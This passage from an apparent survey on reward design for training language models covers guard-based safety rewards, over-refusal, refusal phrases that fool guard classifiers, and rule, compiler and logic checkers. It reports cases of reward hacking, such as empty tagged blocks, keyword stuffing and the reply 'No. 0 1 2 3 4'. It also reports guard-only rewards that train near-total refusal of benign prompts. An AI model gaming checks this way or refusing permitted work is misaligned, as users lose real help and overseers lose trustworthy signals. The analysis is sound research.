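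Human raters found the detoxified models less toxic, so the classifier's scores partly tracked toxicity. But after strong detoxification, raters judged most of the texts with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless, an example of the base-rate effect described in the previous section. Of the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

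A better classifier might avoid this. Faal and Schmitt trained theirs to recognise both whether a comment is toxic and which gender, religion, race or sexual orientation it mentions, so that it could distinguish toxicity from mentions of identity. Before the language model was trained with this classifier, 45% of prompts about African Americans and 37% of prompts about European Americans led to a toxic continuation. Afterwards, the share was 1.8% for both groups.

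A model could do equally well on that measure by changing the subject, so perplexity matters here too. Perplexity stayed level or fell for all four racial groups, which suggests that the model could still write about them. It rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion, so the repair seems to have worked for some groups but not others.

### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a more recent experiment that used a guard model instead of a toxicity classifier. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning first ("thinking mode"). The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, some plain and some disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped the prompts where all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe, since those would give no signal.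 That left 13,700 prompts for thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers. The training algorithm was related to GRPO and also compares the outputs in a group.

The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward is 1 if the guard labels both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. A "controversial" label counts as a failure.

The hybrid reward adds WorldPM, a preference model that scores how helpful an answer is:

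- if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, the reward is WorldPM's score or −10, whichever is lower;
- if the answer is a refusal, it is WorldPM's score or −5, whichever is lower;
- otherwise it is WorldPM's score.

For example, a group of eight answers might contain three unsafe answers, four refusals, and one answer that explains the danger and offers a harmless alternative. If WorldPM scores that last answer 2 and the others above −5, the guard-only reward produces an advantage of +0.77 for the last answer and each refusal, and −1.29 for each unsafe answer. The hybrid reward produces +2.10 for the last answer, +0.26 for each refusal, and −1.05 for each unsafe answer.

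If the policy then improves until it writes seven refusals and one alternative, the guard-only reward is 1 for all eight responses, so every advantage is zero and the policy keeps refusing. With the hybrid reward, the alternative has an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal has an advantage of −0.38.

The Qwen Team measured safety with Qwen3-235B, a large language model, and with WildGuard, a guard model from another group. They also used WildGuard to count refusals. They did not use Qwen3Guard to measure the results, because the policy might have learned to exploit it. The last column gives the share of comparisons that the model won on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness. All figures are percentages.

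| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Direct, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Direct, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

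With the guard-only reward, the policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything in the test. It still worked in general, since its scores on mathematics and coding tests barely changed. With the hybrid reward, the policy became much safer and refused less than before. However, its score in thinking mode on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

The hybrid policy's measured safety depends on the judge. WildGuard rates 1.9% of its direct answers unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rates 13.5% unsafe. The two judges agree about the guard-only policy because it gives bare refusals, which are safe by any standard. The hybrid policy writes real answers to harmful requests, and Qwen3-235B seems to accept less detail about dangerous subjects than WildGuard does. This also seems to have been true before training, when the gap between the judges was 17 points. The technical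 report does not explain the difference.

WildGuard's figure is not necessarily more accurate just because WildGuard comes from outside the Qwen Team. Qwen3-235B is the less independent judge, since an earlier release of the same model helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data, which should make it likely to share the guard's blind spots. Yet it found more unsafe answers than WildGuard did. The hybrid formula may also be more lenient than the guard-only one. The Qwen Team does not state whether the formula counts "controversial" text as unsafe. If it does not, the policy could earn full reward for answers that a strict judge rejects. Determining which judge is more accurate would require people to read the disputed answers.

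The refusal rate also needs careful interpretation, because the test set held 2,000 harmful prompts, which a model is often right to refuse, and only 210 benign ones. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only policy refused about 2,135 of them in direct mode. Even if it refused every harmful prompt, it must also have refused about 135 benign ones, so it refused at least 64% of the benign prompts. The same calculation gives at least 50% in thinking mode.

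The calculation is much less informative for the hybrid policy. A rate of 5.3% is about 117 refusals, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been on benign prompts, so the policy refused between 0% and 56% of the benign prompts. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, neither figure is informative about benign ones. A separate refusal rate for the 210 benign prompts would have answered the question.

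### Over-refusal and the replies to it

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because refusing is the easiest way to be scored safe. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 2% of good answers to harmless prompts and never flags a refusal. Answering then scores 0.98 on average and refusing scores 1. Nothing in a guard-only reward offsets this difference, so training favours refusal however small the rate of false flags. In the Qwen experiment, every training prompt was harmful, but the model also learned to refuse harmless prompts because the same weights produce all of its answers.

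The obvious remedy is to reward helpfulness as well, as the hybrid reward does. Another is to penalise refusals. The hybrid reward penalises every refusal, even of requests that nobody should fulfil, which works only because it penalises unsafe answers more heavily.

*AMARIS* (2026) describes how a broad penalty can go wrong. In this system, a language model scores answers against written criteria, which the system rewrites during training using a record of earlier changes. In one logged case, the policy was refusing ordinary medical questions because recommending a doctor and using cautious language earned reward. An earlier update had penalised all refusals, which reduced the generic ones but later led to overly direct answers about dangerous doses. The new criteria penalised a refusal only when the request was clearly benign and the answer offered neither next steps nor a reason. They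 also gave less reward for standard safety phrases.

Other recent rewards also penalize refusals only on benign prompts. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, mixes benign prompts into training and subtracts a penalty when the model refuses one. The safety term needs far more weight than this penalty, because the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests when the two were about equal. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) takes its safety reward from Qwen3Guard. This reward is worth up to 1.5 points on harmful prompts and up to 0.5 on merely sensitive ones, where the model can also earn a reward for complying.

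All three designs require knowing beforehand which prompts are benign. This is easy for prompts written for the purpose. Requests from real users have to be classified, just as the answers do, and mislabeling a harmful request as benign trains the policy to answer something it should refuse.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, think over-refusal stems from how models reason about ambiguous requests. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models. The models' reasoning rarely explored a harmful reading of the request, and when it did, the final answer tended to be harmful. So a model either refuses without identifying what the user wants, or identifies it and then gives a harmful answer. Kim and Kumar want the model's reasoning to explore the harmful reading and still lead to a safe answer.

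Their reward therefore has two opposed parts on harmful prompts. A moderation service scores the reasoning and the answer for several kinds of harm. The reward for the reasoning is its highest harm score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its highest harm score. On harmless prompts, the reward is for helpfulness only. The Qwen rewards, by contrast, penalise unsafe reasoning as heavily as an unsafe answer.

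The first version added the two parts of the reward and gave the sum to every token. The reasoning kept growing more harmful, but this spread to harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Next, Kim and Kumar skipped outputs whose answers already had the top safety score, but this made the reasoning less harmful, the opposite of what the reward was meant to do. They succeeded by computing two advantages for each output, one for the reasoning tokens and one for the answer tokens.

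They measured safety as the share of attacks the model withstood, and compliance as the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered. The quadratic mean of the two was 0.930, against 0.892 for the same model trained with a reward for safe answers alone. The gain is modest, and a quadratic mean favors uneven results. For example, 100% safety with 80% compliance scores 0.906, while 90% on both scores 0.900. The model has only 1.5 billion weights, and the final version averages the weights of four training runs. It is unclear whether a larger model would gain as much, or whether anyone would want it to show its harmful reasoning.

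### Refusal wording as a shortcut

The refusals discussed so far were real, but a guard can also mistake a response that merely contains refusal phrases for a refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuard's training data and found 10,651 refusals among the responses to harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A guard trained on such data can score well by treating refusal phrases as a sign of safety, whatever else the response contains.

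To test this, Feng and colleagues inserted a refusal phrase into harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. When the phrase came at the start, WildGuard's verdict changed from harmful to harmless for 38% of the harmful responses in one test set. Neutral sentences in the same place changed the verdict for under 1%. The refusal phrase changed the verdict for 6% of responses with the largest Qwen3Guard and 9% with the smallest. For two guards trained on a wider range of safe responses, the phrase had barely more effect than neutral sentences.

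A rough check suggests that the shortcut can't explain all of the 11.6-point gap between the two judges in the Qwen experiment, where WildGuard rated the hybrid policy safer than the other judge did. When a refusal phrase changed WildGuard's verdict on harm, WildGuard also marked the response as a refusal 62% of the time. If such phrases had caused the whole gap, WildGuard should have counted at least 7% refusals, but it counted 5.3%. This assumes that the hybrid policy's answers resemble the ones Feng and colleagues tested.

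Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a guard with this fault supplies the reward. A policy that sometimes mixed refusal wording with harmful content would earn more for those outputs than for the same content alone, and training would make the mixture more common. The hybrid reward offers some protection, because a response that the guard marks as a refusal loses points. But when a phrase misled the largest Qwen3Guard about harm, the guard marked the response as a refusal in only 19% of cases. (The Qwen Team used the middle-sized version for its reward, which Feng and colleagues did not test.)

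The fault can be repaired. Feng and colleagues found a small set of components inside each guard that were responsible for the shortcut and switched them off without retraining the rest. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards detected real refusals about as well as before.

### Harms the reward misses

Some harms remain even if every label is right, because a safety reward usually scores one output at a time. A model that makes every engineer in its stories a man and every nurse a woman may never write a sentence that any reader would flag, since the bias appears only across many stories. Welbl and colleagues list such statistical biases among the harms that their toxicity measure leaves out, and a reward built on the same measure does not train the model to reduce them.

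Rare harms are also a weak spot, because a policy seldom produces them during training and even an accurate guard would have few chances to penalise them. The guard may also be worse at classifying them. The Qwen Team found that the middle-sized Qwen3Guard was good at naming the category of an unsafe text for most categories but poor for copyright, which had few examples. The test did not measure how many violations the guard misses altogether.

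The order of events matters when a model acts as well as writes. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains models that use tools over many steps, such as reading files and running commands. According to the paper, rewards that score each run separately commonly miss preferences that matter for safety, such as refusing early instead of aborting late. Its safety reward comes from a judge that compares whole runs. If an agent deletes half of a user's files and then stops with an apology, a filter that reads only the harmless apology gives it the same reward as an agent that declined at the start.

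## Syntax, format and style checks

Checks on syntax, format and style use exact rules to decide which outputs pass, whereas a toxicity filter has to estimate how readers would react to a text. For example, a check can test whether a Python file parses or whether a response has at most 100 words. These checks are seldom wrong about the property they test, but that property is usually only a small part of what the developer wants.

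### What each check decides

A pattern match compares text with a template, usually a regular expression, a compact notation for sets of strings. A parser tests whether text follows the grammar of a language. A schema validator tests whether structured data has the required fields and whether they hold the right type of value. The data is often in JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. A style linter checks for departures from a style guide.

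A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run and rejects programs that break the language's rules. Many compilers include a type checker, which rejects operations on the wrong kind of value, such as dividing a word by a number. A static analyser searches code, without running it, for patterns associated with bugs or security holes.

All of these checks pass some useless outputs and fail some good ones.

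| Check | What it decides | Useless output that passes | Good output that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | The text fits a template | The required tags with nothing between them | A right answer with a remark after the last tag |
| Parser | The text follows a grammar | An empty Python file | A working Python 2 program, given to a Python 3 parser |
| Schema validator | The fields and types are right | A booking for the wrong day | A correct booking with the price as "20" in quotation marks |
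| Style linter | The code follows a style guide | A tidy function that returns the wrong value | A correct program with one line of 80 characters |
| Compiler or type checker | The program obeys the language's rules | A sorting function that returns the list unsorted | A correct program that needs a library missing from the test machine |
| Static analyser | No listed pattern occurs | A program that does nothing | A program that uses an outdated hash function only to name temporary files |

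The pattern-match row describes a reward function printed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The function gives 1 if the whole response consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block, and 0 otherwise. The pattern accepts blocks with any text or none, so two empty blocks score 1. It allows nothing after the answer block, so even a perfect answer scores 0 if a line break follows it.

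Let P be the set of outputs that have the property a check decides, and G the set that meet the designers' goal. The specification gap is the set of outputs that belong to only one of the two. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 900 parse, and 180 of those do what the user asked. The parser is always right about whether a program parses, so its precision is 100% for P, but it is only 180/900, or 20%, for G.

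That 20% depends on the policy as well as the parser. If the reward depends only on parsing, and the policy learns to write very short programs because they parse most reliably, the share of useful programs among those that pass can fall to almost zero even if the parser makes no mistakes.

### DeepSeek-R1 and later open recipes

*DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared in January 2025 and later in the journal Nature, made rule-based rewards popular. Its developers trained a first model, R1-Zero, on the accuracy and format rules alone, and its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they worried about reward hacking and because retraining those models takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline.

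Even the accuracy score depends on format. A mathematical answer has to appear in a specified place, such as a box, where the program can find it, and a correct answer elsewhere earns nothing. Some format penalties are harsher. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deduct 0.25 when a response lacks a marked code block, so a working program without the marks scores lower than marked code that crashes, which scores 0.

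R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which neither of its rules penalised. For R1 itself, the developers added a third rule that rewarded the model in proportion to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. This reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but they kept it because people prefer readable text. The final stage of training ran for 1,700 steps, and they used the preference-based rewards for general requests only in the last 400 because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

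Later open recipes divide the work the same way. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares mathematical answers using SymPy, a symbolic algebra program that recognises many equivalent expressions, and runs code against test cases. NVIDIA's Nemotron models train on many kinds of task, each with its own check. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all the tasks at once is more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages.

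NVIDIA has changed when it uses learned reward models in training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes separate stages, with verifiable rewards first and human preferences last. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training on both together, with software sending each output to the verifier or reward model for its task. A C++ program, for example, scores 1 if it compiles and earns full credit on its tests, and 0 otherwise.

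### Structured data

Developers often need a model to produce JSON because another program will read it. A malformed object can crash that program, so valid syntax is at least part of the goal here.

A validity reward of 1 or 0 gives an object missing one field the same score as an object missing every field. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore gives partial credit for the valid portion. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives a full bonus when the field names match the expected ones exactly, and otherwise bases the credit on their overlap, which is the number of names in both lists divided by the number of distinct names across the two. If the task expects a date, time and title, and the model writes a date, time and place, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The same paper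 acknowledges that these rewards supervise only the form of an output, and it adds a language model instructed to score the content and ignore the formatting.

If an answer key exists, a program can compare the values too. The reward in *SO-Bench* (2025) is the share of fields with the right content, multiplied by 0.8 if the object breaks the schema. An invalid object with perfect content therefore scores 0.8, while a valid object with half its fields right scores 0.5. That ordering suits a human reader, but a program that rejects invalid objects could use only the valid one.

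In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) measured how many errors a weak check misses. The test used 500 tool calls (structured requests for another program to do something, such as schedule an event), all of them wrong. Ray then added requirements to the check one at a time.

| Requirement added | Wrong calls accepted, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool's name is right | 374 |
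| The values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing but the object itself | 0 |

The largest drop came when the check began comparing values, which is where it starts to test what the call would do. Ray made the wrong calls using known methods and designed the strictest check against those same methods, so the final zero does not show that the check would catch other errors. The set also contained no correct calls, so the experiment could not measure how many of them the strictest check would reject.

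### Checkable instructions

Users often attach constraints to a request, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and a short program can check many of them. IFEval, a popular benchmark, has 25 templates for such constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) asked in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* whether models that do well on IFEval have learned to follow constraints in general or only those 25. They wrote 58 new constraints for a test called IFBench and 29 others for training, and used GRPO to train models on those 29 and IFEval's 25.

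The table shows results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness. The last row adds a learned preference model, which raises the reward for a response that meets the constraints if the response is also good, and lowers it if it is not good.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
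| Constraint checks and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training generalised to constraints the model had never seen, although the model still failed more than half of them. Training generalised less well to new numbers within a familiar constraint. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on that lower range.

The fall on AlpacaEval suggests that the checks did not cover whether a response solved the user's problem. One prompt was a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, with added requirements for certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. The preference model restored most of the lost helpfulness, but IFBench scores then improved by only about 5 points instead of 19.

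*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in newer models. When asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Three language models rated how well the response answered the request, giving it an average of 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek's response without the constraint.

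They then trained small models in five configurations on constraint checks alone. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while judged quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. On three other benchmarks, which score responses against written criteria instead of with programs, only 14 of 45 scores improved. Four of those 14 measured format, the skill closest to the training.

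Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since the best recipe that never repeats a word is worse than the best recipe without that limit. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where both the original and the trained model satisfied the constraints, which shows that better answers were possible within the same limits. Constraint satisfaction also rose and quality fell during reinforcement learning of the released Olmo 3 models, but that training also included other tasks, so the checks may not be the only cause.

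Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. The probability that training should raise is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator does not depend on the response, which leaves two factors. The first is the probability that the response meets the constraints, and the verifier is a proxy for it. The second is how likely the response would be if the user had made the same request without constraints, and the verifier does not measure this. A string of keywords scores well on the first factor but very poorly on the second.

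Adding the second factor directly to the reward favored repetitive text, which is very predictable. One model's responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Yoon and colleagues therefore set a range for each prompt. Before training, the original model answers the prompt once with the constraints and once without, and the average log-probability per token of each answer, given the request alone, sets one end of the range. During training, a response that earns verifier reward gets a bonus of 0.1 if its own average falls within the range. A response below the range keeps its ordinary reward, and one above it gets 0.

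With this reward, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.6. The method lost more than half of the earlier gain in constraint satisfaction, though some of that gain had presumably come from responses that answered nothing. A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same balance. For the smallest model, a penalty large enough to preserve quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, barely above the original 22.2%, compared with 28.8% under the new reward.

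### Compilers and security analysers

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running the code whenever a compiler or tests are available, but notes that the resulting reward is often sparse. On hard problems, every program in a group may fail and score 0.

*RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write fast programs, deals with this by ranking the failures:

| Result | Reward |
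|---|---|
| No program found in the response | −0.05 |
| The program does not compile | 0 |
| It compiles but crashes | +0.05 |
| It runs but gives the wrong output | +0.10 |

Even rewards this small can do harm, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes their scale. If three of four programs fail to compile and the fourth crashes, the advantages are −0.58 for the three and +1.73 for the fourth, the same as for three wrong answers and a right one under a reward of 1 or 0. An empty program that compiles, runs and prints nothing earns 0.10, the most that any failure can earn. Ranking failures helps only if the policy moves on from such programs to correct ones.

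*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) instead rewards each edit for improving the project's score, which falls as errors and warnings increase. Apart from the effect of discounting, a model gains nothing by introducing an error and then fixing it. It could still remove every error by deleting the faulty code. The paper proposes this reward only as a supplement to one for completing the task.

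Security analysers also need to be combined with tests of function, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) tests programs and subtracts a penalty for serious findings by Bandit, an analyser that flags risky Python such as weak cryptography. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) also combines program analysis with tests. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns, 2025) found that a model trained with a reward for general code quality wrote correct code at least as well as a control model trained without one.

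A static analyser's alerts can be wrong for the task. In experiments reported in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), the software stopped a model when an analyser raised an alert, went back, and inserted the finding before the model continued. This used 0.9 to 1.9 times the usual number of output tokens, compared with up to 24.1 times for repeated repair. But when an alert contradicted the task, models tended to follow it and break the program. The experiments did not change the models' weights, but a reward that penalised the same alerts would push a policy towards the same behaviour.

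*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) rejects analysers as rewards because they cover a limited range of weaknesses, are slow and not reliable enough, and in many cases need code that compiles. The paper instead uses a model trained to detect vulnerabilities. DeepSeek's developers chose a rule over a trained model for mathematics, where comparing an answer with a key is fast and rarely passes a wrong answer. Whether a rule or a trained model works better depends on how good a rule the task allows.

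### A linter and a toxicity classifier compared

Before rule-based rewards became common, Korbak, Shi and colleagues used a linter and a toxicity classifier in the same way in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), so the two can be compared directly. They trained small models, with 124 million weights, from scratch. Detoxify, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, scored each sentence of ordinary text. The linter, pycodestyle, scored each line of Python by counting violations of PEP8, the language's style guide.

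"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares five ways of using the scores. Filtering removed low-scoring documents. Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, much as Quark did. Unlikelihood training made low-scoring passages less probable. Two methods from reinforcement learning gave more weight to high-scoring passages.

Conditional training worked best for toxicity, reducing the average score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering produced the fewest style violations. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a great deal but style violations only slightly, even though the style check was exact.

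It did not prevent side effects either. On ordinary language tasks, conditional training roughly matched standard pre-training. The models trained for style fell further behind the standard model on HumanEval, a test of working code. When models had 100 attempts at each problem, only filtering closed the gap. But filtering performed worst for code when measured by the difference from a larger code model's outputs, so how much it harms coding ability is uncertain.

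Korbak and colleagues evaluated the models with the same checks they used in training. This matters little for the linter, because a lower count means fewer violations of the rules it tests. But a lower Detoxify score could mean either less toxicity or more toxic text that Detoxify scores too low.

### Whether a policy can game a rule

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes verifiable rewards as measuring task correctness directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that rules substantially reduce reward hacking, but warns that models can still exploit format tricks, edge cases and memorised tests.

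A policy cannot game a rule-based check on the property that the rule decides, provided that the program implements the rule correctly. Flattery or unusual phrasing cannot make invalid JSON valid, so a policy can satisfy a correct parser only by writing text that parses. A classifier offers no such guarantee, since a policy may find toxic text that the classifier scores as harmless. When the property is the whole goal, as when a program only needs a file it can open, a policy can earn the reward from a correct check only by meeting that goal.

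The claim fails for wider goals, as the response with five numbers shows. Stronger checks have the same gap. Wrong code can pass a set of unit tests, and *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for a proof checker, has to give zero reward to specifications that any program would satisfy.

Rules make a gap in the reward easier to find and sometimes to close. DeepSeek's developers could see that nothing in their reward concerned language, and they added a rule that did. But many requirements have no such rule. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to check every other constraint. Both repairs to instruction training also relied on trained models, because nobody knows how to write a short program that decides whether a response answers the question.

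## Logic and proof checkers

Logic checkers can test more than the form of an output. Some check whether an answer satisfies a puzzle's clues, others whether a conclusion follows from premises or a proof establishes a theorem. A checker is sound if it accepts nothing false and complete if it rejects nothing true. Either property is easy to get alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

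Both properties are relative to a formal specification, a description of the task in a language with exact rules. If the specification omits one of a puzzle's clues, a sound checker can accept an answer that contradicts that clue. This is another example of the specification gap.

### From an answer to a verdict

In a truth-teller puzzle, every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ada says "Ben is a knave", Ben says "Ada and Cleo are the same kind", and Cleo says "Ada is a knave". A policy answers that Ada and Cleo are knights and Ben is a knave. The checker extracts the names and kinds from the answer, works out whether each statement would be true if the answer were correct, and compares the result with the kind assigned to the speaker.

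| Speaker | Kind in the answer | Statement | True under the answer? | Fits the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | knight | Ben is a knave | yes | yes |
| Ben | knave | Ada and Cleo are the same kind | yes | no |
| Cleo | knight | Ada is a knave | no | no |

The checker rejects an answer with even one mismatch. If the policy makes Cleo a knave instead, Ben's and Cleo's statements both become false, as a knave's should be, and the answer passes. The other seven combinations all fail, so a random guess passes one time in eight.

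A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes formulas whose variables are true or false and searches for values that make all the formulas true at once. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), such as the widely used Z3, also handles numbers and other kinds of data. To test whether the clues force Cleo to be a knave, a program gives the solver the clues plus the opposite claim, that she is a knight. If Cleo is a knight, her statement is true, so Ada is a knave. Ada's statement is then false, so Ben is a knight. Ben's statement must then be true, which implies that Ada and Cleo are the same kind, but Ada is a knave and Cleo is a knight. The solver reports that no solution exists, so the clues entail that Cleo is a knave.

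This method requires the premises to be satisfiable without the added claim, because contradictory premises entail everything. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of entailment. If the premises are compatible with both a claim and its negation, the claim is possible but does not follow.

A proof assistant checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, which most current work uses, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example, a theorem that assumes a = b (named h) and claims b = a. The proof is a single command that applies the symmetry of equality to h. Lean translates the command into a full proof expression, and a small program called the kernel checks that the expression has the type b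 = a. If the policy offered h itself as the proof, Lean would reject it because h has the type a = b.

Longer proofs use many commands, called tactics, and the software that runs them is large. In principle only the kernel has to be correct, because it rechecks whatever the tactics produce. A rejection does not show whether the theorem is true, since the policy may have written a bad proof of a true statement.

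### Puzzle answers as rewards

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 truth-teller puzzles with three to seven people. The reward added a format score of +1 or −1 to an answer score of +2 for a full match with the solution, −1.5 for a partial mismatch, or −2 for a missing or unreadable answer. In the right format, the rejected answer about Ada, Ben and Cleo would have earned −0.5 in total, and the correct one +3.

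Xie and colleagues' first rules for the format were too loose. The model skipped the reasoning section, guessed repeatedly, or filled the section with the phrase "thinking process here". The researchers tightened the rules each time they saw such behaviour, and they describe the final version as nearly unhackable. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. Accuracy on eight-person puzzles, which were not included in training, rose from 1% to 67%.

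In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 35 kinds of puzzle, most with their own generator and each with its own checker. The reward is 1 if both the format and the answer are right, and 0 otherwise. They removed eight kinds of puzzle for their 7-billion-weight model because its training accuracy on them was still zero after reinforcement learning. Their 32-billion-weight model scored 25.5% on BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, against 17.5% for the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model. The smaller model scored 8.0%, below its instruction-tuned counterpart's 12.4%.

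Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer more than 100 problem generators with checkers in *REASONING GYM*, and they add a format reward of 0.2 to an accuracy reward of 1. Training a small model on logic tasks alone raised its accuracy on graph problems from 19.8% to 28.9%, but its accuracy on games fell from 8.4% to 7.6%. They attribute the steep early rise in reward partly to the model learning the format. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one can therefore overstate how much logic the trained model has learned, and a comparison with a model that already follows instructions is more informative.

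The answer key works for truth-teller puzzles because each has exactly one solution, but many problems have several. Suppose a prompt asks for one way to pack 50 widgets into boxes of four and boxes of six, which can be done in four ways. A key that stores only "five of each" would reject the other three, whereas a program that tests whether 4x + 6y = 50 accepts them all. *ReSyn* (2026), which generates training puzzles automatically, reports experiments in which checking answers with a program gave a more reliable reward than comparing them with a stored solution.

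### Solver feedback

A solver can also reward the formula that a policy writes on the way to its answer. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained models to translate a puzzle into formulas, run a solver and say whether the constraints can all hold. The reward has four parts:

- 0.1 if a program can find the answer;
- 0.1 if the solver code runs and uses the required solver;
- 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer;
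- 1 if the policy's formula is logically equivalent to the true one.

When there are only two possible answers, the average reward for guessing is slightly below zero, so a policy that can only guess gets a higher reward by outputting that the answer is unknown. To test whether two formulas are equivalent, Z3 searches for values that make one true and the other false. If no such values exist, the formulas are equivalent.

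Without the equivalence reward, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.2%, and the share of formulas equivalent to the true one fell from 94.0% to 80.6%. Some outputs only loaded the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn the 0.1 reward for working code. However, the equivalence test needs the true formula, which doesn't come with a puzzle from a magazine or a question from a user. Sun and Meel had it because their puzzles started as formulas, which a language model then put into words.

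Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, use Z3 to judge each step of the reasoning. A step earns credit if it follows from the clues and adds something new, meaning that the earlier steps and the puzzle's general rules do not already imply it. The reward is

R = 0.15 (parses) + 0.10 (format) + 0.60 (accuracy) + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process

where process = 0.40 (novelty) + 0.30 (consistency with the answer) − 0.15 (contradictions). The process term counts only if the clues, as the policy has translated them, are satisfiable.

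The process reward improved accuracy only when it included the novelty credit. For one model with 4 billion weights, accuracy on a set of grid puzzles was 67.3% with the better of two rewards based mainly on the answer, and 73.7% with the full reward. Without the novelty credit, accuracy was 61.4%, lower than with no process reward, and solved puzzles took an average of 35 steps instead of 22. Ali and colleagues point out that a policy can keep producing valid steps by restating what it has already established.

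Ganguly and colleagues use the solver to select training examples, not to compute a reward during training. They sampled attempts from a teacher model and kept those that reached the right answer and included a working, non-trivial formalisation of the problem. They then trained models to imitate these attempts and to prefer them over weaker ones. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy per attempt rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%.

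### Lean and prover training

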